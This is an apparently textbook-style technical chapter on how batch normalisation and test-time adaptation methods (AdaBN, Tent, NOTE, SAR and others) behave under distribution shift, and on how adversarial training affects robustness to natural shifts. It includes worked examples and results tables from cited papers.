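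## How does normalisation help or hurt under distribution shift?

Fog, noise, a new camera or an adversarial attack can change the mean and variance of a network's channel activations, so the running statistics that batch normalisation (BN) stored during training no longer match the new activations. Recomputing these statistics from the new images takes little compute and greatly reduces errors on common corruptions. It helps much less with most natural shifts, and it can make a network nearly useless when a batch contains mostly one class.

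### Why running statistics fail

During training, batch normalisation (BN) gives each channel a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. Later layers learn to work with values in the resulting range.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, but mean 2 and variance 4 on images from a new camera. Normalising with the running statistics from training leaves an activation of 4 unchanged, and the next layer rarely received a value that large in training. Normalising with the mean and variance of the new images turns it into (4 − 2)/2 = 1. This matches training, where an activation one standard deviation above the channel's mean also became 1.

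Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how far such changes go. For one channel, their distance between the two sets of statistics is

$$\sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2} ,$$

where $s$ stands for the source (training) data and $t$ for the test data. It equals 2.24 in the example. On ImageNet-C, a larger distance, scaled by the source statistics and averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50, went with a higher error. The relation was nearly a straight line within each family of corruptions, such as noise or blur.

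### Instance normalisation and style

A designer can avoid the problem by using a layer that stores no statistics. Instance normalisation computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each channel of each image. If a new camera multiplies every value in a channel by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$, the output does not change:

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} .$$

Early layers respond to simple colours and edges, so a change in brightness, contrast or colour cast often roughly shifts and rescales the activations in each of their channels. Instance normalisation in these layers removes most of these style differences during training, so the network cannot learn to depend on them.

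Instance normalisation also discards the overall strength of a feature. Suppose a channel detects orange, and its values at four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 1 in one image and 0, 0, 0 and 4 in another. The layer turns both into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If ripe fruit is a stronger orange than unripe fruit, later layers can no longer get that information from this channel.

Designers therefore often limit instance normalisation to part of the network. Pan and colleagues' IBN-Net (2018) applies it to some channels in the early layers and uses BN elsewhere. *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) lists its results on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and is scored on the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, divided by the area they cover together. After training on street scenes from a video game, IBN-Net averaged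 33.0% on four other street datasets, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary network. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that using instance normalisation throughout a network made its confidence on CIFAR-10-C more realistic but lowered its accuracy.

### Replacing the statistics

Yanghao Li and colleagues proposed AdaBN in 2016. It keeps BN and all the trained weights but recomputes the means and variances on the new data, without needing labels. Nado and colleagues describe AdaBN as using the whole new dataset, or a moving average over it. In 2020, they and Schneider's team separately showed that a single batch of test images is often enough.

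A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues mix the two sets of statistics:

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the test statistics, $n$ is the number of test images in the batch, and $N$ is the number of images that the source statistics count for. Setting $N=0$ replaces the running statistics completely, and a very large $N$ leaves them as they were. When $N=n$, the channel in the example gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.5, so the activation of 4 becomes $3/\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.9$. You et al. average the standard deviations instead of the variances, so the activation becomes 2.0. Neither method uses the variance of the pooled source and test images, which would be 3.5 because the source and test means also differ.

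For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error is 76.7 with the running statistics. With mixed statistics it was:

| Test images in the batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 |

The statistics of one image depend on its content as well as its corruption, and giving them half the weight was far worse than not using them at all. With a smaller weight, using even one image reduced the error by five points. A batch of 32 gave nearly the full benefit.

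Replacement also adds to the gains from data augmentation. It lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 65.3 to 51.0 when the network was trained with AugMix, and from 53.6 to 45.4 when it was trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix. Schneider and colleagues tried replacement on 25 standard networks, and all of them improved, typically by about ten points.

Corruptions also harm networks that have no running statistics. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an error of 72.4, and one with no normalisation had 72.0. Both did better than BN with running statistics, but much worse than BN with recomputed statistics (62.2). BN therefore makes the harm somewhat worse, but part of the problem lies in its running statistics, which are easy to correct.

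The correction has to start early in the network. When Nado and colleagues used batch statistics only in the last BN layer, a network did worse on CIFAR-10-C than with no correction. They also found that reusing the first batch's statistics for all later images with the same corruption reduced performance very little, so the statistics don't have to come from the batch that the network is classifying.

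### Natural shifts

The results on other shifts are much less consistent. The table compares accuracy with running statistics and with complete replacement:

| Test images | Running | Replaced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2% | 50.7% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled together | 38.9% | 39.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and so on) | 36.2% | 40.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
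| ObjectNet | 21.8% | 24.0% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.0% | 58.3% | Nado and colleagues |
| PACS | 85.3% | 83.7% | You and colleagues |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 63.9% | You and colleagues |
| VLCS | 77.2% | 57.9% | You and colleagues |

Shuffling the corruptions removed almost all the gain, although the images were the same. A single mean and variance can correct a change that affects the whole batch in the same way, but not a different change in every image. This probably explains the small gain on ObjectNet, where viewpoints and backgrounds vary between photographs. Group normalisation did better there, with 29.2%. ImageNet-V2 closely resembles ImageNet, so the running statistics already fit and the batch only provides a noisier estimate of them. The error on ImageNet-A's deliberately difficult photographs stayed above 99%.

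The losses on PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, three domain generalisation datasets, are more surprising, because the method seems well suited to differences in style between domains. You et al. suggest that the new statistics no longer match the trained weights. To test this, they trained a new classifier on the network's features, using the correct labels from the new domain. This classifier made fewer errors with replaced statistics than with running ones. The features therefore still contained the necessary information, and the problem was how the original classifier used them.

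Replacing the source statistics only partially avoided these losses. With 90% of the weight on the source statistics, accuracy rose to 87.9% on PACS, 68.4% on Office-Home and 77.8% on VLCS, all above the unadapted network. In segmentation, a weight of 70% raised the score on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, from 28.4% to 43.9% for a network trained on the video game. You et al. compared different weights on the segmentation test sets, so a designer who must choose a weight in advance may gain less.

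Networks pre-trained on very large datasets also gain little from replacing the normalisation statistics. For a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, replacement changed the ImageNet-C error from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it raised the error from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues saw a similar decline in performance in a network trained on 300 million extra images, and they suspect that many of those images already resembled the corrupted ones.

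### Tent

Dequan Wang and colleagues went a step further in 2020 with Tent, which also trains BN's scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ on the test images. The images have no labels, so Tent reduces the entropy of the predictions instead of the usual loss:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all the probability on one class. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

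1. Classify the images using the statistics of the batch.
2. Average the entropy of the predictions.
3. Take one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every BN layer to lower this average, and leave all other weights alone.
4. Start the next batch from the new values.

In the comparison by You and colleagues, replacing the statistics lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 59.5% to 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the statistics lowered the error from 43.5% to 20.4%, and Tent lowered it to 18.6%, so most of the benefit there came from replacing the statistics.

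Lowering entropy makes predictions more confident, whether or not they are right. If most of them are right, the update tends to help. On DomainNet, a dataset whose images vary greatly in style, a network with mixed statistics had 41.0% accuracy, and adding Tent reduced it to 35.4%. You et al. attribute the loss to errors that the updates reinforced. Their method, Core, reached 43.8%. It penalises overlap between the probabilities of different classes instead of penalising entropy.

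### Small batches and single-class streams

Tests of these methods usually shuffle the images, so each batch contains a mixture of classes. In real use the images arrive in the order the camera records them, and a car's camera on a motorway may record almost nothing but other cars for an hour.

Suppose a channel has the value 3 on dogs and 0 on everything else, and one image in ten shows a dog. The channel's mean is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.9, so BN turns the value for a dog into (3 − 0.3)/0.9 = 3. If every image in a batch shows a dog, the batch mean is 3. BN subtracts this mean, so each dog gets a value of 0 and the feature that identifies the class is lost.

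Small batches have a milder form of the same fault. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain few classes, and only secondarily because they contain few images. They calculate that a CIFAR-10 batch contains 9.3 of the ten classes on average if it has 128 images, and 1.8 if it has two. Their formula wrongly treats every combination of class counts as equally likely. For independent draws the averages are 10.0 and 1.9, so their point still holds. However, a batch does not need to contain every class. Schneider and colleagues' batches of 32 images had at most 32 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and still gave nearly the full benefit.

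Su and colleagues' remedy is a moving average over past test batches:

$$\mu_i=m\,\mu_{\text{batch}}+(1-m)\,\mu_{i-1} .$$

With $m=0.1$, a batch's weight falls by a tenth each time a new batch arrives. If we ignore batches with less than a tenth of the newest batch's weight, the average covers about 21 batches, or about 42 images when each batch has two. The average reacts more slowly when the weather or the camera changes, and it gives little protection if the same class fills all 21 batches.

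Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, tested clustered streams directly. They presented the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions to a ResNet-18 in batches of 64, either shuffled or with images of the same class arriving close together. They also used driving images in their original order, with artificial rain added. The error rates were:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, clustered | Driving in rain |
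|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Batch statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 39.6% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 10.9% |

Tent went from the best method in this table to the worst when only the order of the images changed. On the driving images, its error was more than three times that of the unadapted network.

NOTE, Gong and colleagues' own method, makes two changes. The first is a layer that uses the running statistics and corrects them only when an image's own statistics differ from them by more than a threshold. For a channel with running standard deviation $\sigma$ and $L$ positions, the threshold for the mean is $4\sigma/\sqrt{L}$, and the layer corrects only for the excess. With $\sigma=1$ and $L=256$ the threshold is 0.25, so an image whose mean differs by 0.1 gets no correction, and one whose mean differs by 1 gets a correction of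 0.75. The layer treats the variance the same way. This keeps some of the benefit of instance normalisation without discarding every difference between images.

The second change is a memory of 64 test images. Once the memory is full, a new image from a less common class replaces one from the most common class. NOTE has no labels, so it balances the classes using the network's predictions. After every 64 images, it uses the memory to update the statistics and take an entropy step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

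On CIFAR-10-C, the new layer alone reduced the error to 24.6% in both orders, so most of the gain came from correcting each image separately. But Gong and colleagues put this layer into the network before training, so a user cannot simply add the full method to an existing network with BN. On the driving images, NOTE's advantage over no adaptation was smaller than the variation between runs.

### Long runs

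Tent starts each update from the previous one, so its errors can accumulate. If a few updates bias the network towards one class, its predictions for that class become more confident, and the next updates reinforce this bias. Entropy is lowest when the network assigns all the probability to one class, even if it predicts the same class for every image.

One remedy, used by CoTTA (2022), is to repeatedly reset a random selection of weights to their values from the original training. CoTTA also learns from predictions averaged over several versions of the network and the image.

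SAR, which Niu and colleagues published in 2023, leaves out images with unreliable predictions and looks for parameters at which a small change does not raise the entropy much:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|u\|_2\le\rho}\;H(\theta+u) .$$

Here $\theta$ is the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers, and $H$ is the average entropy on the remaining images. The problem has the same form as adversarial training, but $u$ perturbs the network's parameters instead of the image. A noisy update is less likely to ruin a network whose entropy is stable under such perturbations. Neither remedy allows the method to check whether a confident prediction is correct.

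### Networks without batch normalisation

Transformers and some recent convolutional networks use layer normalisation, so they have no running statistics to replace. Entropy minimisation could train their learned scales and offsets, but the standard Tent code trains only those in BN layers.

A comparison from September 2026 shows the consequence. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026), in *Adapting Without Gradients*, tested two ResNets with BN and four networks with layer normalisation on all the corruptions and severities. Their average accuracies were:

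| Method | CIFAR-10-C: BN | CIFAR-10-C: layer norm. | CIFAR-100-C: BN | CIFAR-100-C: layer norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.0% | 86.7% | 48.4% | 65.1% |
| Tent | 85.7% | 86.7% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| SAR | 85.7% | 87.3% | 62.9% | 66.1% |
| CASTER | 85.7% | 87.4% | 63.4% | 68.1% |

Tent trained no parameters in the networks with layer normalisation, so its predictions were exactly those of the original networks. EATA, a later method that selects which images to learn from, had the same fault in its standard code. Averaging all six networks on CIFAR-10-C would give Tent a gain of 4.6 points, although it gained 13.7 points on the ResNets and nothing on the others. The average would also make Tent look weaker than SAR for a reason unrelated to entropy. A few lines of code can make Tent train layer normalisation too, so results listed under "Tent" in two tables may come from different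 methods.

On both test sets, the unadapted networks with layer normalisation were more accurate than the ResNets after any form of adaptation. The networks also differ in size and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, but switching to a newer network can improve accuracy more than adapting an older one.

Khazem and Mohamed Serouis' own method, CASTER, changes no weights. It stores the mean and covariance of each class's features, estimates the overall shift in features from a test batch, and applies the same shift to the stored classes before classifying. It ran at 1,076 images per second on a ResNet-50, compared with 667 for Tent and 386 for SAR, which needs two gradient computations per update. CASTER still depends on a representative batch. On ImageNet-C, with 64 images per batch and 1,000 classes, shifting the classes lowered accuracy by 21.2 points.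 A built-in check detected the problem and returned the original predictions for every batch. SAR gained 4.6 points in the same test.

### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models compare an image with a written description of each class, which gives adaptation more to work with. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, divide current methods into two groups. Training-based methods adjust the written prompt or some of the model's weights. Training-free methods store information from earlier test images and use it to correct the scores. For a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, which uses layer normalisation, they report these average accuracies:

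| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.5% | 61.2% |
| Tent | 25.2% | 61.9% |
| TPT (adjusts the prompt) | 24.9% | 63.7% |
| TDA (training-free) | 26.2% | 62.4% |
| BATCLIP (best earlier method) | 30.1% | 73.8% |
| SubTTA | 32.2% | 76.3% |

Tent does change the results here, so this version must train something other than BN. Its average gain is small, but its effect varies widely between corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy under reduced contrast from 62.4% to 80.7% but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 37.9% to 15.4%. The model was already wrong about most of the noisy images, and lowering the entropy of its predictions made them worse.

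SubTTA, the method of Zeng and colleagues, trains the image encoder's normalisation layers so that the main directions in which image features vary line up with the main directions in which the class descriptions differ. It then keeps only the part of each image's features that lies along the text directions. This is meant to remove details such as a blue sky, which might otherwise make the model mistake a dog for a bird.

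Another recent method trains the same layers with better provisional labels. In *From Inference to Adaptation*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe that corruption distorts the similarity between images and descriptions more than the similarity between images. Their method, ORIGIN, therefore labels a whole batch together, so that similar images tend to get similar descriptions. It also requires every class to receive the same total weight in each batch. With ten classes and a batch that contains only dogs, 90% of the weight would have to go to wrong labels. ORIGIN therefore still needs mixed batches, even with layer normalisation instead of BN, because its labelling step assumes that the classes are balanced.

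Vision-language methods have thus mostly replaced the objective and the source of the labels, but several still train normalisation layers. They have no equivalent of the simplest BN correction, which needs no labels or gradients.

### Malicious inputs in a shared batch

Batch statistics also create a security problem. If a company processes images from many users in one batch, each image affects the predictions for the others, which cannot happen with running statistics.

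Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary images. An attacker supplies 4 of the 64 images in a batch, with values of about 16 in that channel. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4. An activation of 2 from another user's image is now normalised to (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25 instead of 2, although that image has not changed. The range of real pixel values limits how extreme the activations can be, but an attacker can make small changes in many channels at once.

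Mixing in the source statistics reduces the effect but does not remove it. With equal weights, the activation in the example becomes 0.51. Tent adds a risk because the malicious images also influence the scales and offsets it keeps for later batches. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to unlabelled test data exposes a model to such attacks.

An operator can avoid most of this by computing the statistics once from trusted images and then freezing them. Nado and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy only slightly when the corruption was constant. Processing each user's images separately also works, but it makes small or single-class batches more likely. Layers that normalise each image alone don't let one user's images affect another's predictions, unless the system also learns from the images it receives.

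### Test-time normalisation as a defence

If an attack shifts the statistics of many channels, recomputing them might undo some of the damage. Awais and colleagues' gains under PGD suggested this, but Walter and colleagues found almost no benefit under AutoAttack.

Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tried a more elaborate version. A second network, trained on different data, processes the same image and supplies the means and standard deviations for the first. They expect an attack to disturb the second network less, because it was trained for another task. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

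| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive BN, clean images only | 87.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 51.6% |

The method took a quarter of the computation of adversarial training, though it must run two networks at inference. Lo and Patel gave the attack full access to both networks, which is the right threat model, but they ran PGD for only five steps and report no results under AutoAttack. They argue that the gradients are reliable because the whole system is differentiable. Differentiability rules out missing gradients but not vanishing ones, which Athalye and colleagues also found in broken defences. The 31.5% is therefore best read as an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is already 20 points below the accuracy of adversarial training.

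The method did better against an attack that resembles a printed sticker covering a tenth of each video frame. It kept 24.4% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for a network trained on PGD perturbations. Neither network had trained on stickers, so the gap may be due more to the narrowness of adversarial training than to the strength of the statistics.

Recomputing normalisation statistics is unlikely to help much against an attacker who knows how the network normalises its inputs, because the attacker can search for a perturbation that still causes an error after the correction. New statistics can help correct for fog because it changes a channel in much the same way in every image, regardless of the network.

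## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to the other?

Adversarial training improves accuracy on unattacked images under some distribution shifts and reduces it under others. Accuracy tends to rise under noise but fall in fog and when familiar backgrounds change. The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, meaning their accuracy on attacked images, drops by about 20 percentage points on average when the data shift.

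### Gains on noise, losses in fog

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies carry differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise adds much more high-frequency content than natural images have, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this difference to explain where adversarial training helps. Some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, were:

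| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 |

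Average accuracy rose, but the mean corruption error worsened from 100 to 108. The score uses the ordinary network as its baseline instead of AlexNet, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. The rise in error on brightness from 5% to 13% therefore outweighs the fall on shot noise from 32% to 17%.

Some of the adversarially trained network's losses on corrupted images come from its lower accuracy on clean ones. It trailed the ordinary network by fewer points on brightness and contrast than on clean images. Fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions that lowered its accuracy more than the ordinary network's, relative to clean images (14.6 points versus 6.3). The loss can be larger when contrast changes are severe. Yin and colleagues cite a finding by Ford and colleagues that adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from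 85.7% to 55.3%.

To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. Filtering out fine detail before the images reached an ordinary network had a similar effect. It improved robustness to noise and most blurs but reduced robustness to fog and contrast changes.

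Frequency is only a partial explanation, though. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have most of their content in the low frequencies.

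The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents adversarial training as a way to improve generalisation to shifted data, without distinguishing between kinds of shift. The results on fog show that this claim is too broad, though it holds in some cases, such as noise on CIFAR-10 and the recordings in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025). AdvProp also improved accuracy on several shifted test sets, but it does not aim for robust accuracy.

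### Why adversarial training can favour the background

Many natural shifts change what surrounds an object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such surroundings. They begin with linear regression, where the target is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W .$$

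Here $X$ is a list of Gaussian features, $W$ is noise, and $\theta^*$ is non-zero only for the core features. The remaining features are spurious: they correlate with the core features but have no influence of their own on $Y$. An attacker with an $\ell_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the squared error of a predictor with weights $\theta$ to

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

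Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, and the attacker's norm decides how to measure their size. Suppose the target equals one core feature, and a spurious feature is almost a copy of it. Two sets of weights then predict about equally well:

| Weight on core, spurious | $\ell_1$ attack (largest weight) | $\ell_2$ attack (Euclidean length) | $\ell_\infty$ attack (sum of weights) |
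|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Using both features lowers the penalty under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. It doesn't help under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the attacker can change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$. The exception is a spurious feature with a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives the same predictions with a penalty of 0.33, because a change of $\varepsilon$ has less effect on the model's output.

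Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features, a predictor trained on all five features was consistently more vulnerable than one trained only on the core features.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on images, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. ImageNet-9 has test sets in which each object appears on a new background, taken either from the same class or from a random one. Waterbirds pastes land birds and water birds onto photographs of land or water, and 95% of its training images match the bird to its usual habitat. The table counts the networks that lost more accuracy than an ordinary ResNet when the background stopped matching:

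| Test set | $\ell_2$ training | $\ell_\infty$ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a large $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinarily trained one. The evidence for $\ell_\infty$ training is much weaker, as the linear model would predict. In the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new last layer on frozen features. Adversarial training may have removed the fine detail that distinguishes the birds from those features, leaving the background as the best remaining cue.

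They also compared accuracy on shifted ImageNet test sets. As adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion, but accuracy on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, fell by more. They attribute the larger drop to broken correlations, since the corruptions in ImageNet-C leave the background in place. But a constant proportion is the wrong standard for natural shifts. Crabbé and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracy of ordinary networks on five shifted sets, including ObjectNet. On that line, a network with 75% ImageNet accuracy keeps 46% of that accuracy under shift, while one with 60% keeps only 39%. Some of the extra loss on ObjectNet would therefore occur in any less accurate network.

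A misleading cue can raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, so that the tint helped to predict the class, and kept this correlation in the test set. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images. Robust accuracy on the training distribution therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the intended features.

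### When perturbations reduce reliance on a misleading feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. Their data have a core feature, which clusters around $+\mu_1$ or $-\mu_1$ depending on the label, and a spurious feature, which clusters around $\pm\mu_2$ and agrees with the label in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples (95% in their illustration, a range of values in their theory). In the test data the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so it does not help predict the label.

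Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean data, and use it to perturb every training example once.
2. Fit a second linear classifier to these fixed, perturbed examples.

They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data. When the spurious correlation was moderate, perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ budget improved accuracy over a wide range of settings. When it was strong, these perturbations helped only if the core feature was easier to separate into its two clusters than the spurious one. If the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations lowered accuracy.

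A short calculation for a least-squares classifier shows where these conditions come from. Measured in the direction of the correct label, the core feature averages $\mu_1$ and the spurious one averages $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because some examples point the wrong way. An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both averages, so the smaller one loses the larger share. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and equal spread within the clusters:

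| $\zeta$ | $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ | Core average | Spurious average | Reliance on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1, 2 | 1.0 to 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 to 1.7 (−6%) | Rises |
| 95% | 2, 1 | 2.0 to 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 to 0.8 (−11%) | Falls |
| 70% | 1, 2 | 1.0 to 0.9 (−10%) | 0.8 to 0.7 (−13%) | Falls |

An $\ell_2$ attack instead moves each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. The spurious feature is less reliable because it has exceptions, so the classifier gives it less weight relative to its average. The attack therefore removes a larger share of the core feature's average, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

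The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that $\ell_2$ perturbations tend to increase reliance on spurious features, and that the effect of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations depends on which feature is stronger. Wang and colleagues add that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can help. They confirmed the pattern with perturbations recomputed at every training step, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. It is hard to measure how separable the core and spurious features are in photographs, so the conditions can't yet be used to predict how adversarial training will affect a particular image classifier.

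### Non-robust features that mislead

Ilyas and colleagues described non-robust features as useful on ordinary images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these features can also cause errors on unaltered images. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at a small $\ell_2$ budget. The robust network was right and the ordinary one wrong on 2,140 images (4.3%), which they call jammed. The reverse happened on 5,002 images (10.0%). Across 17 robust networks, the jammed share ranged from about 3% to 5%.

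Removing high frequencies from the jammed images let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. On images that both networks had classified correctly, the same filter reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 85.1%. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the high frequencies of jammed images onto other images, the network gave those images the original wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that the fine patterns mislead the network only in combination with the rest of the image.

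Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the images out of the jammed set, but a similar number of new images entered it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the weakness persists while the images it affects change.

Chance could explain much of this. Any two networks make some different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many images would count as jammed if both networks were ordinary. The ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed set is zero by definition, so any change to the images can only raise it. One would also expect turnover after a crop if the images were near the boundary between two classes. Comparing the ordinary network with a second ordinary ResNet-50, trained from different random weights, would show how much of the effect is due to non-robust features.

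Even if the explanation is right, ignoring non-robust features causes more errors than it corrects on ordinary images. The robust network corrected 2,140 errors but made 5,002 new ones, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points.

### How much robust accuracy survives a shift?

Most tests of robust accuracy attack images from the training distribution. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked images from shifted distributions. They evaluated 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, on the 15 common corruptions at five severities and on four natural shifts for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A full test needs 80 attack runs per network, so they used MM5, which gives similar results to AutoAttack and is about 32 times faster.

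With the standard budgets, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 20 points for those trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. For the $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10, the drop was 30 points under fog and 32 under reduced contrast. The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks. CARD-Deck and PLAT were leading methods for common corruptions on RobustBench.

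| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT were the most accurate under distribution shift but had almost no robust accuracy, so their robustness to corruptions did not carry over to adversarial attacks.

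Li and colleagues emphasise that the most robust networks lose the most points of robust accuracy under shift, but these networks also start with higher robust accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16 kept 63% of its robust accuracy and the fast-trained network kept 58%, so the stronger network held up slightly better proportionally. Averages can hide sudden failures. Under Gaussian noise, the average network lost 9 points of robust accuracy, but one method, HAT, lost 46.

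For most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted data rose almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original data, much as Miller and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues extrapolated these lines and estimated that a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original data would have only 66% robust accuracy under shift on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget and 43% on ImageNet. For ImageNet images in fog, robust accuracy rose only about one point for every ten-point gain on clear images.

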